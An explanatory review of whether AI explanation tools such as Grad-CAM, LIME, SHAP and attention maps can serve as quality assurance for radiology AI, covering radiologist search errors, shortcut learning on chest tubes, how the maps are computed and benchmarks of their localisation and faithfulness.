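# Can explanation tools serve as quality assurance for clinical AI in radiology?

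## How radiologists read with AI, and three checks proposed for highlighted regions

Radiologists diagnose disease from X-rays, ultrasound, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Many now read some scans with artificial intelligence (AI) software that estimates whether a given finding, such as a lung nodule, is present. The software often also highlights part of the scan. The highlight may be a detection mark, which is a box or outline from a model trained to locate findings. It may instead be an attribution map, a heatmap of the pixels that most influenced the model's output, which many papers call a saliency map.

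Several research groups and at least one vendor have proposed using such highlighted regions for quality assurance, meaning a routine check that catches errors before they harm a patient. Some want to catch the software's mistakes, some want to catch the radiologist's, and others want to know whether a model has learned to recognise the wrong thing.

### How radiologists search a scan and miss findings

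Expert radiologists get useful information from their first glance at an image. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, describe an experiment in which radiologists saw chest X-rays for a fifth of a second and still classified about 70% of them correctly. After the first glance, radiologists search the image by moving their eyes from point to point, and at each stop they can reliably detect a lung nodule only within a few degrees of where they are looking. Experts leave much of the image unvisited because they have learned where disease tends to be. CT scans require more searching because the reader scrolls through a stack of slices. In one study, radiologists searched on average 26% of the lung tissue, which contained 75% of the nodules.

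Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine recorded radiologists' eye movements to sort missed lung nodules on chest X-rays into three kinds. In a search error, the radiologist never looks at the nodule. In a recognition error, the radiologist looks within 2.8 degrees of it for less than 600 milliseconds. In a decision error, the radiologist looks for longer, which suggests that they noticed the spot and wrongly dismissed it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) reports about 30% search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

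Those shares are rough because researchers use a single time limit to separate recognition errors from decision errors, and *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (2021) points out that different abnormalities take different times to recognise. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* (2021), a review of lung cancer detection, reports that readers had rarely failed to look at the lesions they missed, and that decision errors were less common on CT than on X-rays. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe recount, 20 of 24 radiologists searching a chest CT for nodules failed to notice a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted, although their eyes had rested on it for a third of a second on average.

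A highlighted region can draw a radiologist's attention back to an area they didn't examine properly because of a search or recognition error. After a decision error, the radiologist has already studied the area, so the highlight only shows that the software's assessment differs from theirs.

Estimates of how often radiologists err depend on which scans are counted. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* (2025) cites an estimate that radiologists make errors on 33% of abnormal chest exams. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier research in which radiologists disagreed with one another on 1–3% of X-rays in the everyday mix of normal and abnormal scans, many of which contain nothing to miss.

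*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026) contrasts two ways of using AI for computer-aided detection (CAD). When the software acts as a second reader, its marks appear only after the radiologist has searched the scan in the usual way. In concurrent reading, the marks are on the screen from the start and may change how the radiologist searches.

### Scores, thresholds and the chest tube problem

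An image classifier is a model that takes in a scan and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, for each finding it covers. A score above a set threshold counts as a positive call, meaning the model reports the finding as present. Sensitivity is the share of scans with the finding that get a positive call, and specificity is the share of scans without the finding that do not get one.

Suppose a classifier scores ten chest X-rays, four of which show a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung). Those four score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and the other six score 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier detects three of the four pneumothoraces, a sensitivity of 75%, and correctly clears five of the six X-rays without one, a specificity of 83%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises sensitivity to 100% and cuts specificity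 to 67%.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off at every threshold, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen scan with the finding scores higher than a randomly chosen scan without it. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The scan with the pneumothorax scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUC is 21/24, or 0.875. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

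A model can achieve a good AUC for a bad reason. Doctors treat many pneumothoraces with a chest tube that drains the air, and the tube is visible on the X-ray, so a model can do well by detecting tubes. Suppose the patients who scored 0.95 and 0.80 already had tubes. Excluding those patients lowers the AUC to 9/12, or 0.75, and at a threshold of 0.5 the model detects the pneumothorax in only one of the two remaining patients, who are untreated and for whom a warning would matter most.

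Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but is not the disease itself. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026) list several known cases, including pneumothorax models that relied on chest drains. They point out that AUC, sensitivity and specificity measure how often a model is right, but not what it bases its answers on.

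### Checking the AI's answer

In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on public collections of chest X-rays and laid heatmaps over the images. They argue that if a radiologist can see that a chest tube is the only evidence for a pneumothorax, she can confidently reject the prediction. But this only justifies rejecting the model's evidence. The patient probably got the tube for a reason, and some air may still be there, so she has to look for the pneumothorax herself before she calls the X-ray clear.

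Aktas and colleagues phrase the same idea as questions for the radiologist to ask. Is the model attending to the correct region, or to labels, artefacts or patient identifiers? Does its confidence match the difficulty of the case?

*Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives radiologists a rule for using heatmaps to spot predictions that may be unreliable on breast ultrasound. Phyllodes tumours are rare, often recur, and are hard to tell from fibroadenomas, which usually need only monitoring. The group's model first separates the two, then grades phyllodes tumours as either benign or borderline/malignant. Its heatmaps run from red, for the areas with most influence, to blue. The model focused on features inside the tumour in the cases it classified correctly, but captured the key features poorly in those it misclassified.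 The group therefore advised radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable when the heatmap focused beyond the tumour's edges or was mostly blue.

Six radiologists read the test cases twice, at least four weeks apart, first alone and then with the model's scores and heatmaps. Their average accuracy in telling the two tumour types apart rose from 82.7% to 87.6% for the senior radiologists, from 67.7% to 76.6% for the attending radiologists and from 64.2% to 82.1% for the residents. It is unknown whether the rule contributed, because the radiologists saw the scores and heatmaps together. The model alone was right 87.3% of the time, so a resident who followed the scores and ignored the heatmaps would also have improved. In describing the heatmaps, the group gave no count of how often stray or blue ones came with wrong predictions or with right ones. The images were also close crops around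 tumours that a radiologist had outlined, which probably left the heatmaps little room to stray.

### Checking the radiologist's reading

A highlighted region can also prompt radiologists to recheck their own reading rather than the AI's. *Improved Semantic Segmentation of Tuberculosis—Consistent Findings in Chest X-rays* (2021) proposes maps that force the radiologist to verify the first reading before the report goes out. In one of its examples, the map highlights the diseased upper right lung and also a few spots in the upper left lung, where the experts had marked nothing. The paper counts these extra spots as a benefit because they would make the radiologist check again, although they would be a fault if the map were used to judge the AI's answer.

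Topff and colleagues evaluated a commercial product of this kind on past X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. The software, ChestEye Quality from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, analyses the X-ray, extracts the findings from the radiologist's signed report, and flags the case if the X-ray seems to show a finding that the report omits. A reviewer then sees the report and the X-ray, with a heatmap over the suspected finding.

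The software flagged 5,289 of 25,104 X-rays. A radiologist on Oxipit's staff reviewed the flagged X-rays in under five hours, at about three seconds each, and kept 47. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of those as clinically relevant misses: 25 lung nodules, six pneumothoraces and four consolidations (patches of lung where fluid or other material has replaced the air). That is one confirmed miss for every 151 flags. A mismatch between image and report triggered each second look, and the heatmap only helped the reviewer verify the mismatch, so these figures describe the whole system, not the heatmap's contribution.

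A second look at a scan can start from the radiologist's own gaze instead of an AI's opinion. In 1990, Kundel, Nodine and Elizabeth Krupinski gave radiologists feedback on spots they had looked at for a long time but not reported. Wu and Wolfe say this helped, but they also cite experiments in other settings where telling people where they had looked was of little use.

*Seeing through experts' eyes* (2026) proposes GazeX, a model trained on radiologists' eye movements and reasoning. GazeX highlights regions along with its findings. On one X-ray, it marked an opacity behind the heart that only one of the radiologists had reported. It missed 27% of findings overall, compared with an average of 20% for the radiologists, but a second reader that misses more can still be useful if it misses different things.

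### Auditing the model for shortcuts

Reviewers can also examine highlighted regions across many patients to learn what a model relies on. Wollek and colleagues did this for a transformer model and found that both of their mapping methods highlighted chest tubes on some images instead of the pneumothorax. The model's AUC, between 0.84 and 0.95 on three test collections, did not reveal this problem. Aktas and colleagues recommend making such reviews routine, with radiologists reporting implausible behaviour to the developers. According to *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022), saliency methods were originally meant to alert people to models that pick up on the wrong features of an image.

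A map can be reliable enough to audit a model but not to check a single answer. Suppose a map misleads on one patient in five. Maps of 200 X-rays might still reveal that a model relies on tubes, as long as the errors are scattered. But that error rate may be far too high for checking the answer on one patient's scan.

Some proposals combine these uses. *Global–local feature fusion* (2026), a paper on brain tumours in MRI, suggests heatmaps for flagging suspicious regions in second reads, for quality assurance, and for retrospective auditing when images and patient outcomes diverge. Evidence that heatmaps work for one of these uses would not show that they work for the others.

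### The report that clinics already use the maps

It is hard to establish how much of this happens in hospitals. Saporta and colleagues wrote that clinical practices were using saliency maps for quality improvement and quality assurance, and that the maps were also used to annotate datasets. A trade press report, Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* (2022), repeated the claim about clinics.

The original sentence cites only *CheXseg* (Gadgil, Endo and colleagues, 2021), which used saliency maps as rough, easy-to-produce labels for training a segmentation model. Such a model outlines disease pixel by pixel. Adding the maps to a small set of radiologists' outlines raised the model's average overlap with expert outlines from 0.246 to 0.270, where 1 would be a perfect match. This supports the point about annotating datasets. However, the paper's main text describes no clinic that uses the maps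 for quality assurance, and its introduction calls them untrustworthy for interpreting medical images.

Some clinics may well have used them this way, but the citation does not document it. Saporta and colleagues also name large vendors whose chest X-ray products display the location of findings. This is evidence that highlighted regions reach radiologists, but not that anyone treats them as a check.

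### What has to go right

For a radiologist to use a map to check the AI's answer, the map must reflect what the model computed, which researchers call faithfulness. It must also look different when the answer is wrong. The radiologist then has to notice the difference and reject wrong answers without also rejecting correct ones.

To check a radiologist's reading, the software must detect an abnormality she missed and mark it closely enough to draw her eyes to it. The mark does not need to explain the model. The radiologist must then look again, recognise the abnormality and change the report. False marks must be rare enough that she keeps looking again, and she must not start reporting disease that is not there.

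An audit can succeed only if the shortcut is in a particular part of the image, like a chest tube, rather than spread across it, like a scanner's overall image quality. The maps must be faithful across enough patients for a pattern to emerge, and the reviewers must recognise that pattern as a shortcut. Someone must then confirm it, for instance by measuring how well the model performs on patients without tubes, and retrain the model, restrict its use or withdraw it.

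## How highlighted regions are computed

Attribution maps that look alike can come from very different calculations. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is one of the most common methods in radiology.

### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, which are image classifiers that pass a scan through many layers of small pattern filters. The last of these layers produces feature maps. Each map is a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the scan. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026), the network turns a 320-by-320-pixel chest X-ray into 1,024 feature maps of 10 by 10 cells each.

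To explain a positive call for pneumothorax, the software starts from the raw score. This number can be positive or negative, and the network converts it to the 0-to-1 scale at the very end. The software then works through five steps:

1. It computes the gradient of the raw score with respect to every number in every feature map, meaning how fast the score would change if that number changed slightly.
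2. It averages the gradients within each feature map, which gives one weight per map.
3. It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results, cell by cell.
4. It sets negative values to zero.
5. It enlarges the small grid to the size of the scan and lays it on top in colour.

In symbols, y is the raw score, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k in cell (i, j), and Z is the number of cells:

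αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

The first line gives the weight of each feature map and the second gives the heatmap. Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values because they probably belong to other objects in the picture. When they used the maps to locate objects in everyday photographs, keeping the negative values raised the error rate from 60% to 75%.

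Suppose a network has two feature maps of four cells each. It averages each map, multiplies the averages by class weights of 0.5 and −0.25, and adds the results to get the raw score. Many networks also add a constant, called a bias, but this one does not.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Feature map 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
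| Feature map 1 × 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Feature map 2 × −0.25 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Weighted map | 2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Negatives set to zero | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Both feature maps average 1, so the raw score is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The four cells of the weighted map add up to 1, which is four times the score. Each cell contributes only a quarter of its map's average, so the gradients are 0.125 and −0.0625, and Grad-CAM produces the same map divided by four. The software removes this difference when it rescales the colours.

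The heatmap shows only one bright corner. It omits the evidence against the finding, on the right side of the grid, which was half as strong as the evidence for it. If the second feature map were zero everywhere, the raw score would double to 0.5, but the heatmap would look the same. If that map's two values were 5 instead of 2, the raw score would fall to −0.125, which is about 0.47 on the 0-to-1 scale. At a threshold of 0.5, the model would no longer make a positive call, but the heatmap would still show the same bright corner.

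Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a version that flips the sign of the gradients to show the evidence against a class. In the example, it would highlight the right side of the grid.

### Why the map is not a second opinion

The weighted map in the example adds up to a multiple of the score because of how the network is built. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced Grad-CAM's predecessor, the class activation map, for networks that average their final feature maps and pass the averages through a linear layer, which computes a weighted sum. An average is a sum divided by the number of cells, and the order of addition makes no difference. Adding up the cells first and then the weighted feature maps gives the score. Adding up the weighted feature maps first gives the map, which still contains the same total:

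sum of the weighted map = number of cells × (raw score − bias)

Chapagai and colleagues point out that this applies to DenseNet-121, a network common in chest X-ray research. They compared the class activation map with Grad-CAM on eight X-rays, before removing negative values from Grad-CAM and after correcting for the number of cells. The two differed by at most 0.00002, on maps that peaked at about 31.

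A class activation map shows how much each region of the image contributed to the network's score, so it can't check that score independently, as a second radiologist could by reading the same scan. When the network makes a confident false call, the weighted map must still add up to a large number, so it will be bright somewhere, and that brightness is no extra reason to believe the call.

The map shows a location, which the raw score does not. A score of 0.25 could come from the edge of a collapsed lung or from a chest tube. In Chapagai and colleagues' tests, however, the location did little to separate right calls from wrong ones.

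The equation is exact only for this kind of network. If other layers sit between the feature maps and the score, Grad-CAM's weights give a linear approximation that holds near the scan being explained, and the map's values may not add up to the score. The map still comes from the same network, so it is not an independent reading either.

The enlargement in the last step can also make the highlighted regions look more precise than they are. On a 10 by 10 grid laid over an X-ray 35 centimetres wide, each cell is 3.5 centimetres across. That is wider than any lung nodule, since radiologists call anything larger than 3 centimetres a mass. The smooth colours on the screen come from interpolation between these cells.

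### Hiding parts of the scan

Some methods change the scan, run the network again and record how the score changes, without using the network's internal numbers. The simplest, occlusion, slides a blank square across the image and records where it lowers the score. The size of the square affects the result. Selvaraju and colleagues tried widths from 10 to 90 pixels and chose 35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one.

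Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The software divides the scan into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out. It runs the network on each copy, then fits a simple formula that predicts the network's score by adding up one weight for each visible patch. Copies that resemble the original more closely count more in the fit. The patches with the largest positive weights become the highlighted region.

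LIME can only attribute a model's output to patches of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", a behavior that the presence or absence of patches cannot explain. The formula also assumes that the effects of individual patches can be added together, so it can fail when the network's output depends on a combination of patches.

LIME can give a different map on a second run because it may draw different random copies of the scan. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns of several sources of uncertainty in fitting these explanations. The map can also depend on what replaces a hidden patch. Ribeiro and colleagues used grey, while Chapagai and colleagues used zeros. Filling a patch of lung with black could make it look like air, which might add evidence of a pneumothorax instead of removing evidence of disease.

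*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which uses a rule from game theory to divide credit for a model's score. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.1 when both a chest tube and the edge of a collapsed lung are hidden, 0.7 when only the tube is visible, 0.5 when only the lung edge is visible, and 0.9 when both are visible. Revealing the tube adds 0.6 if it is revealed first and 0.4 if it is revealed second, so the tube's SHAP value is the average, 0.5. Revealing the lung edge adds 0.4 or 0.2, for an average of 0.3. The two values add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

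The calculation needs a score for every combination of visible and hidden regions. The number of combinations grows from four with two regions to more than a million with 20, so practical versions estimate the values from a sample. Chapagai and colleagues took 100 samples per explanation and still limited LIME and SHAP to at most 500 X-rays per site because of the computation required.

Many versions of SHAP also assume that the regions vary independently, as Lundberg and Lee explain, but neighbouring parts of a chest X-ray are correlated. A scan with half a rib missing is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's score for it may be a poor guide to how the network handles real patients.

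### Tracing the score back to the pixels

Grad-CAM stops at the final feature maps, but software can also follow the gradient back to the pixels. The resulting map shows how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score. It is much more detailed than a Grad-CAM map and usually looks like scattered specks.

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) traced some of the noise in gradient maps to gradients that fluctuate sharply. When they gradually altered a photograph, too slightly for a person to notice, the gradient at a single pixel changed significantly. Their method adds random noise to many copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each and averages the maps. They recommend noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies.

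Smilkov and colleagues had to judge the results by eye because nobody knew what the correct map was. A cleaner map is easier to read, but they acknowledge that the specks might accurately reflect how the network works. The added noise can also push pixels outside the range of a real image. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that almost every SmoothGrad map contains further noise from this source, in a proportion of up to 12.6%.

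Gradients have another weakness, called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates it with a one-input model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would assign the input no importance, although the input is the only reason the output is 1.

Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image, usually a black one, and changes it gradually into the real scan. The software averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies it by the pixel's total change:

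attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient of the score for pixel i on the path from x′ to x

Here x is the scan and x′ is the baseline. In the one-input model, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the change in the input, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the model's score. For any network that meets mild mathematical conditions, the attributions add up to the difference between the scan's score and the baseline's.

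*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) notes that with a baseline of zero, pixels with values near zero never show up on the map because they barely differ from the baseline. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, so a black baseline could hide the pixels that make up a pneumothorax. The paper adds that there may be no baseline that suits every image.

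Even methods with careful mathematical foundations can divide credit for the same output differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs are 1 and 3 and both baselines are zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally. The researchers say that preferring one answer over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

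### Attention maps

A vision transformer cuts the scan into square patches and combines information from them over many layers. In each layer, attention weights determine how much each patch contributes to the others. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) tested models that divide an image into 196 patches and add a class token, an extra element that collects information for the final answer. The simplest attention map shows the class token's weights on the patches in the last layer.

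These weights are attractive as an explanation because they come from the model's own calculation. However, a large weight shows only that a lot of information came from a patch, not whether that information raised or lowered the score. The last layer's weights also omit most of the path that information took through the model, because the patches at that layer already contain information mixed in from elsewhere in the scan.

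Attention rollout is meant to trace information from the input through every layer. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), which introduced the method, points out that attention weights alone leave out the residual connections, through which each layer passes its input directly to the next. Rollout averages the attention weights in each layer, combines them equally with an identity matrix to represent the residual connections, and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers.

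*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) explains that rollout produces the same map for every finding because the calculation doesn't use any class's score. A chest X-ray model with 14 outputs would produce one rollout map for all 14. A radiologist who wants to know why the model reported a pneumothorax might be looking at a map that reflects an enlarged heart instead.

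Other versions also use gradients. Wollek and colleagues multiplied the attention weights by their gradients for the chosen finding and set negative values to zero before combining the layers. This makes the map specific to one finding, but it discards evidence against that finding, as Grad-CAM does.

Comparisons of these methods disagree on which is best. Chung and colleagues found that attention maps generally did better than Grad-CAM on four medical datasets, and that a method combining gradients with relevance scores from all layers did better still. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) found that Grad-CAM was more precise than a gradient-weighted rollout on blood cell and breast ultrasound images. The two papers tested different models and compared Grad-CAM with different methods, so both results can be right.

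Chapagai and colleagues measured how much each method concentrated its highlighting on the chest, and then how well the methods agreed across X-rays, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For the convolutional network, agreement between Grad-CAM and SHAP was 0.66 to 0.79 depending on the hospital, while LIME's agreement with either was 0.06 to 0.45. For the transformer, Grad-CAM's agreement with LIME or SHAP was at most 0.22.

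*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns that a radiologist with two conflicting maps shows confirmation bias if she keeps the one that matches her own view. It recommends checking the validation data, reporting the conflict to the vendor or the hospital's informatics team, and judging the scan without deferring to either map.

### Explaining a normal result

These methods all explain an answer by highlighting parts of the scan, which helps little when the answer is that nothing is wrong. A radiologist can check a reported pneumothorax by looking at the highlighted spot, but she has to examine both lungs completely to check that there isn't one, whatever the map shows.

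In the worked example, removing the pattern in the top left corner would lower the raw score to −0.25 and leave the heatmap blank. The heatmap would also be blank if the image contained a pneumothorax that matched neither learned pattern. A reader therefore can't tell from a blank heatmap whether the lung is healthy or the model missed a finding.

Some models have a separate "no lesion" output, which gives the software a positive score to explain. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared several methods on such a model for breast MRI. All the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in a malignant case, but the highlighted areas varied from method to method in a case without a lesion. Grad-CAM and a gradient-weighted rollout did about equally well on tests of how much the highlighted areas affected the model's output, yet their maps of cases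 without lesions looked noticeably different. Since those cases had no correct region to highlight, a radiologist would have had no basis for choosing between the two maps.

Software can also draw a convincing heatmap for a finding that the model has rejected. Selvaraju and colleagues made invisible changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The probability for "cat" was practically zero, but Grad-CAM still highlighted the cat when they asked for that class. They presented this as a strength of the method. In a radiology product, a heatmap could therefore mark exactly the right place for a finding that the model reports as absent.

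### Colour scales and cut-offs

Smilkov and colleagues found that the choice of how to colour the numbers in a map can greatly affect the impression it gives. Showing only the size of each value, without its sign, makes evidence against a finding look like evidence for it. A few extreme pixels can also leave the rest of the map almost black, so the researchers recommend capping values at the 99th percentile.

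Many programs also rescale each map to its own maximum, so the strongest area is always bright red, even if it barely affected the score. On a map scaled this way, mostly blue means that the evidence is concentrated in a small area, which could be a small tumour. It would indicate weak evidence only if all patients' maps shared one scale, so whether to follow Yan and colleagues' advice to distrust mostly blue heatmaps depends on how the software scales them.

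The colours have no fixed meaning. In one figure from Selvaraju and colleagues, red marks the evidence for a class in the Grad-CAM images, but blue marks it in the occlusion maps beside them.

A cut-off turns a gradual map into a region with an edge. Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the map's maximum, and Zhou and colleagues used 20%. If four neighbouring cells have values of 100, 60, 18 and 5, the first rule highlights three of them and the second highlights two. Both groups then drew a box around only the largest connected area. On a scan with two separate nodules, this would leave one unmarked.

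Chung and colleagues instead kept the top 5% of pixels and drew the tightest box around them. This rule highlights about 2,500 pixels in a 224 by 224 image whether or not there is any disease. If those pixels form two small spots in opposite corners, the box covers nearly the whole scan.

### How detection marks differ

A detection model learns locations directly from scans on which radiologists have drawn boxes or outlines. Training adjusts the model until its marks match theirs as closely as possible. For a new scan, it returns a list of marks, usually with a separate score for each, or no marks. The classifiers behind most attribution maps learn only from labels for whole images, such as "pneumothorax: yes", but a box made from a heatmap can look exactly like a detection mark.

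A misplaced mark therefore means different things in detection and attribution. If a detection mark lands on healthy tissue, the model has given a wrong answer. If an attribution map highlights healthy tissue, the model may have used the wrong evidence, or it may have used the right evidence and the map may show it incorrectly. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to mathematical criteria because every experiment they could think of failed to distinguish these two problems.

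Models trained on locations also tend to produce more accurate locations. Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2015 on everyday photographs. With five guesses per image, a network trained only on image labels put its boxes in the wrong place or named the wrong object in 37.1% of cases, compared with 26.7% for a network of the same family trained on boxes. The size of the gap may not carry over to radiology, because radiology images differ greatly from everyday photographs and both kinds of model have changed since.

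Even a well-placed detection mark shows only where the model detects a nodule, not which features of that area or its surroundings led to the detection. Auditors looking for shortcuts need to know those features, because a detector could learn to put its pneumothorax boxes wherever a chest tube enters the chest, and many of them would be close to the right place.

Saliency maps and detector outputs are easy to confuse. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes a warm-coloured area over a nodule on a chest CT as a saliency map, but software can draw a detector's output in the same colours. To tell which one she is seeing, a radiologist has to ask the vendor whether the model was trained on marked locations or only on labels.

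## Whether the maps mark disease and reflect the model

A map used to guide a second look at an image needs to highlight the right place, which is tested against a reference outline of the disease. Auditing a model for shortcuts depends on the map being faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model relied on. Testing this requires an experiment on the model.

### Overlap and hit rate

Researchers score how well a map locates disease by comparing it with an outline or box that radiologists drew. Intersection over union (IoU) measures the overlap by dividing the area the two share by the total area that either covers, so a perfect match scores 1. Suppose a lesion fills four squares of a grid laid over an X-ray, and the map highlights nine squares, including three of the lesion's. Together they cover ten squares, so the IoU is 3/10, or 0.3.

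Hit rate is the share of maps whose hottest point falls inside the outline. The map in the example counts as a hit if its hottest square is inside the lesion and a miss if that square is just outside, although the IoU is 0.3 in both cases.

Some other measures make maps look much better. Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle, in *Is our attention misplaced?* (2026), report that maps agreed with radiologists' annotations on 88% to 97% of pixels in chest X-rays and mammograms. Their measure also counts pixels as agreement when neither the map nor the radiologist marked them. By that measure, the map in the example would score 93% and a blank map would score 96%.

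### The CheXlocalize benchmark

For their 2022 study, Saporta and colleagues built CheXlocalize, a set of chest X-rays on which two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding. Three other radiologists marked the same findings, and their agreement with the first two served as the human benchmark. The group compared seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, and designed the scoring so that a wrong classification did not count against the map.

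Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 network generally did best, but its overlap was on average 24% below the human benchmark and its hit rate 29% below. Chapagai and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026, with a hit rate of at most 57.5%, compared with 88.8% for radiologists.

The gap varied greatly between findings. The model was excellent at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers (AUC 0.969), but the map's hottest point landed on the device only 36% of the time, compared with more than 90% for the points radiologists chose. The gap was largest for lung lesions (nodules and masses), where overlap was 76% below the benchmark and the hit rate was 66% below. There were few such cases, so the hit-rate gap could plausibly be from 35% to 92%.

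On consolidation, the map's overlap was more than double the human benchmark. That is arithmetically possible only if the outlines drawn by the two groups of radiologists overlapped by less than 0.44, so the result reflects how hard consolidation is to outline as much as how well the map performed.

Overlap was higher for larger lesions and lower for elongated or irregular ones. The group suspected that the coarse 14-by-14 grid behind each map was the cause. A radiologist who reviewed the maps with them found that the highlights often crossed anatomical boundaries and merged separate lesions into one large area. These problems most affect small nodules and the thin rim of a pneumothorax.

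Small lesions are also where a second look could help most. Most of the misses in Topff and colleagues' study were lung nodules, and a radiologist hardly needs a map to find an enlarged heart. Overlap also tended to be lower when the model was less confident, although the correlation was weak (0.285), so a faint finding would tend to get a worse map than an obvious one.

### How much a typical location already earns

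Hearts and lungs sit in roughly the same place on every frontal chest X-ray, so a map can earn a good score by highlighting the usual location of a finding. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured this effect by turning each map into a box and moving the box, without resizing it, to another position, such as the centre of the image. If a map carries information about the patient, its original box should score higher than the moved one.

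For an enlarged heart, a fixed box passed the lenient overlap test every time. For the other seven findings in one large collection, class activation maps and Grad-CAM beat the best displaced box on two to four. On CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM averaged 0.598 and its displaced boxes averaged 0.606. The test can be passed, because radiologists passed it on between four and seven findings out of seven or eight, depending on how Qiu drew the boxes and which group served as the reference.

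Grad-CAM's boxes passed on only 13% of nodules. But whenever only one of the two boxes passed, it was the model's box, not the displaced one. The map therefore contains some information about where nodules are, but far too little to guide a radiologist reliably to the right spot.

The score depends on the cut-off used to turn a map into a box. At the usual setting, the median class activation box was 5.9 times as large as the radiologist's. Even a perfectly centred box of that size cannot have an IoU above 1/5.9, or 0.17. Applying a stricter cut-off to the same maps shrank the boxes and raised the share with an IoU of at least 0.1 from 53% to 59%, but it lowered the share with an IoU of at least 0.5 from 14% to 6%.

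### Randomised weights and retrained networks

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, ran four tests of eight saliency methods on chest X-rays with pneumothorax or pneumonia. The first test compared each map with an "average mask", the average of all the radiologists' outlines in the training and validation data, which is the same for every patient. Only XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients by adding up its scores within regions of the image, beat the average mask. Networks trained on marked locations beat all eight methods. For pneumothorax, the average mask scored 0.142, XRAI 0.224 and the trained network 0.404, out of a maximum of 1.

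The second test replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This removes what the network learned about disease, so its map should change. If the map barely changes, it cannot reflect what the network learned and may just trace edges in the image. The new map passed if it resembled the original less than maps of two different X-rays resemble each other.

The last two tests compared maps from separately trained networks. Repeatability is the similarity between maps from two networks with the same design, and reproducibility is the similarity when the designs differ. The table gives each answer for pneumothorax first, then pneumonia.

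| Method | Beats the average mask | Changes with random weights | Repeatable | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | No / no | Yes / yes | No / yes | No / yes |
| XRAI | Yes / yes | No / no | Yes / yes | No / yes |
| Integrated Gradients | No / no | No / no | No / no | No / no |
| SmoothGrad | No / no | No / yes | No / no | No / no |

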